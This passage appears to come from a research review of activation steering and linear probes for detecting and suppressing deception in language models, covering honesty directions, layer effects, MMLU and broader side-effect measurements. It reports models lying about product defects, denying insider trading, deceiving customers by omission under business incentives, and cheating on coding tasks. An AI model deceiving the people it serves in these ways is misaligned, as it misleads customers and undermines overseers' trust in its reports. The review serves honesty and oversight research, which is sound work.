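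Let the boundary be 0, and let honest and dishonest answers have average readings of 1 and −1. Herbster and colleagues' best uniform setting adds four times the gap between the averages, which is 8. If the readings for honest answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the target is $1 + 36 \times 0.2 = 8.2$. The mirror method's best setting was $\alpha = 4$. Suppose that single-token readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

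| Average reading of ordinary tokens | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, like honest answers | 64 | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| 0, at the boundary | 64 | 37 | 8 |

When ordinary tokens look like honest answers, only about 2% of them fall below the boundary, and both conditional methods do far less damage than the uniform one. When ordinary tokens lie around the boundary, half of them fall below it, and the target method moves each of those a long way. Herbster and colleagues attribute the lost MMLU points to this second case, since ordinary text in Llama has readings near or below the honesty boundary. The mirror method does less damage here because it changes borderline tokens only slightly.

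As with the detector in Yocam and colleagues' method, the condition only reduces how often the edit acts. When the edit does act on a token, it also changes any wanted content that lies along $v$. MMLU can't measure that loss because its questions give the model no reason to deceive. A better test would put a difficult calculation into the question about the failure and check whether the steered model both reports the failure and gets the calculation right.

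### Lies that nobody asked for

A further problem with instructing a model to deflect is that the direction might encode obedience to the instruction, while the lies that matter most in practice are ones that nobody requested. Glover's *Caught and Corrected* describes an experiment without such instructions. In 48 scenarios, a model learns an inconvenient fact, such as a defect in a product it is selling, and someone asks about it. A second model graded about 6,900 answers for deception, and the direction is the contrast between deceptive and honest answers.

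Reading along this direction separated lies from honest answers to the same scenario with a score of 0.84 to 0.97 in four models, where 0.5 is chance. Glover then ordered the models to conceal the problem and steered them against deception. Steering raised the share of honest answers from no more than 7% in any model to 77% in Gemma-3-4B, 89% in Gemma-3-12B, 99% in Gemma-3-27B and 88% in Llama-3.3-70B. When the prompt included a request for honesty instead, only 1 to 11% of answers were honest. Steering can therefore override an instruction to conceal, at least in these scenarios.

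The sample answers show that steering can make a model exaggerate, which the honesty score does not detect. In one scenario, a battery has a confirmed defect and loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered 4-billion-parameter model wrote to the customer that the battery "degrades completely" and is "unfixable", and the grader rated this as fully honest. Every scenario contains bad news, so an edit that makes the model exaggerate bad news will score well. The only side effect Glover describes checking for is loss of coherence, which occurs at higher doses. At 1.67 times the best dose, the same model kept repeating that it needed to cover something up.

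The direction could detect deception at 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but steering along it worked at only 3 to 9. The gated account predicts something like this, because an edit has to come after the model sets the switch and before it uses the switch. But steering for other behaviours also tends to work best in the middle layers, so the pattern may have another explanation.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) found a direction in smaller models that could be used to detect deception but not to control it. Subtracting it did not restore the truth in any of eight cases, and adding it to honest runs produced incoherent text instead of lies. Eight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. The lies also came from a role-play prompt ("Let's play a fiction game"), while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. As Nyoma acknowledges, a classifier trained on these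 examples may detect the role-play format rather than deception, and removing a sign of role-play needn't restore the truth.

Nyoma also used a control that more studies could adopt, a "naive liar" trained to give the same wrong answers without first learning the right ones. A direction that separates deception from naive lying can't merely encode that the answer is wrong. (Nyoma's own comparison is less convincing, because the deceptive model's prompts contained an extra trigger word and the measure used rises with prompt length.)

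Two informal experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, illustrate how a direction can be mislabelled. One derived a direction from five questions about a faulty car, which the model answered as either an honest mechanic or a salesman. Subtracting this direction made answers on other topics more factual, but it also removed mockery and hype, so the direction seems to encode putting on a performance. The only control was a single random vector. The other experiment subtracted a direction that predicted cheating on a coding task, but this did not consistently reduce cheating in comparisons of 30 to 50 answers each.

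### Do different kinds of lies share a direction?

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and self-chosen deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to fabricate or omit information, while others only gave it an incentive to do so. At layer 35, the directions from the two kinds of prompt had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 for random directions. The directions therefore overlap substantially, but projecting out one would still leave 73 to 81% of the other's squared length.

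Steering transferred better than these cosines suggest. The table gives deception scores from 0 to 100, before and after Luikham subtracted each direction.

| Prompt | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Self-chosen direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to fabricate | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Told to omit | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Incentive to fabricate | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Incentive to omit | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |

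Few answers to the incentive prompts contained fabrications, so Luikham looked at the fabricated answers separately. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of them honest and subtracting the self-chosen direction made 86% honest, consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29. Random vectors of the same length made 35% honest. Without this control, researchers could easily mistake a general disturbance for the removal of deception.

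Detection and steering also worked best at different token positions. Probes worked well on the answer's tokens, but at the last token of the prompt their accuracy on self-chosen lies was only 53%, where chance is 50%. Yet directions computed at that last token steered best. There, the directions for instructed and self-chosen lies were almost at right angles at layer 35, just above the layers Luikham steered, but subtracting either one reduced deception. A successful steering vector therefore needn't be the only one, or the true component.

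A direction derived from instructed lies is useful for other kinds of deception too, but detecting instructed lies well is weak evidence that it will detect the others. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained probes on instructed contrasts and simple role-play, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. At a workshop described in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, researchers judged transcripts of simple instructed deception too easy or too unrealistic to be informative. They also agreed that any serious paper must justify its claim that the model is lying.

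Realistic examples of deception may be hard to collect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gave customer-service agents a business incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Deception was widespread across the eight kinds of service for Llama-3.1-8B, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 hardly ever deceived customers in most of them. A researcher studying one of the more honest models would have few self-chosen lies from which to estimate a direction. Many of the lies were omissions (88% of those about security deposits), and an answer that deceives by omission may contain no false statement for a classifier to detect.

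Shkolnikov raises a more basic objection to labelling by outcome. Suppose a program tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and deny it. Labelling by transcript would count this as deception, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov tests whether the benefit of misleading influences a model by comparing two false reports. Denying a trade that took place protects the profit, while admitting to one that never happened gains nothing. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, the benefit probably influences its reports.

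This comparison would also help with subtraction because it includes cases where the honest answer is a denial. Herbster and colleagues' training scenarios lack these, so a direction fitted to both cases would be less likely to encode confession. Even then, the goal of protecting the profit might come from the role in the prompt, and Shkolnikov argues that such a goal isn't automatically the model's own. An edit that works by making the model abandon its role could also disrupt roles that users want it to play.

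### A concept or a list of words?

Steering might reduce deception in a much shallower way, by making words such as "trick" less likely and words such as "honest" more likely. *Liar, Liar* (Gupta, 2026) and a companion version, *The Depth of Deception Steering*, propose a test of this. At the end of a transformer, each possible next token has its own row of weights, which turns the final activation into a score for that token. A vector added in a middle layer affects these scores directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what the layers in between compute.

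The test blocks the direct path for a chosen list of words. Let the rows of $A$ be the weights for those words, adjusted for the rescaling that precedes them. The part of the steering vector $v$ that directly changes their scores is $A^{+}A\,v$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, so the test uses

$$v_\perp = v - A^{+}A\,v$$

If $\beta(v)$ is the model's score on a deception benchmark when steered with $v$, the statistic is

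$$\rho = \frac{\beta(v_\perp) - \beta(0)}{\beta(v) - \beta(0)}$$

Suppose the full vector raises honesty from 54% to 81% and the trimmed one raises it to 74%. Then $\rho = 20/27$, or 0.74. If steering only changes the listed words, $\rho$ should be near 0 and fall as the list grows. If it works through later layers, Gupta expects a value between 0.5 and 1 that hardly depends on the list. (Blocking the direct path for every word is impossible, since only the zero vector would be left.)

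Gupta gives the mathematics and the predictions but no measurements, so the question is still open. A high $\rho$ would be easier to interpret than a low one. A low $\rho$ could mean that steering acts on words, but it could also result from losing the removed part's influence on later layers. Removing the rows for an equal number of unrelated words instead would be a useful control. With 100 words and 8,192 dimensions, this would remove only about 1.2% of a random vector's squared length.

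Existing results give some reason to doubt the shallow explanation. The direct path carries a vector unchanged from any layer to the output, so steering that worked only through this path should succeed at late layers as well as in the middle. But Herbster and colleagues found a clear peak around layer 26 of 80, though the comparison is rough because each layer has its own direction. Also, when Glover's steered model reported the true error rate of 12.0%, the decisive token was a number, which would not be on a list of deception-related words.

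### Side effects that general tests miss

Exams like MMLU may be a poor way to detect damage. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects on a much wider range of behaviours, using 17 datasets. The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to be more willing to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to be less biased. They didn't steer deception, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

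The paper compares five methods. Two remove a direction computed from a difference of means, and one of these also adds a constant. The other three add a vector computed from a contrast of multiple-choice answers, from principal components, or from prompts designed to bring out a concept. The paper defines *entanglement* as the root-mean-square change across all the datasets outside the behaviour being steered.

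Reasoning was the most stable area, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong conversations, changed far more, deteriorating by 76% in the worst case. Moral judgements and political views also shifted. Reducing one type of hallucination moved Gemma to the left politically and Llama to the right. For hallucination, the score for the intended improvement exceeded the entanglement score in only 2 of 15 combinations of method and model. Four of the five methods made Gemma hallucinate more.

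Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt met a condition. For harmful requests, this kept the full effect and brought entanglement close to the level of their cautious default, which rejects directions that change ordinary answers too much. Conditional steering worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so steering was triggered too often. Herbster and colleagues' target method had a similar problem with ordinary text. In Siu and colleagues' tests, reducing hallucinations that contradict the prompt made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even with a condition.

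If honesty steering behaves in the same way, a small loss on MMLU is weak evidence that the model still treats people well. The steering could also weaken the model's ability to reason about other people's lies. A model needs that ability to recognise a scam or judge whether a witness is credible, and the ability may well rely on some of the same directions as deception. Among Us would be a convenient test. Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors, who have to lie. Steering the crew, who have to work out who is lying, would show whether the model can still recognise deception after an edit that stops it from deceiving.
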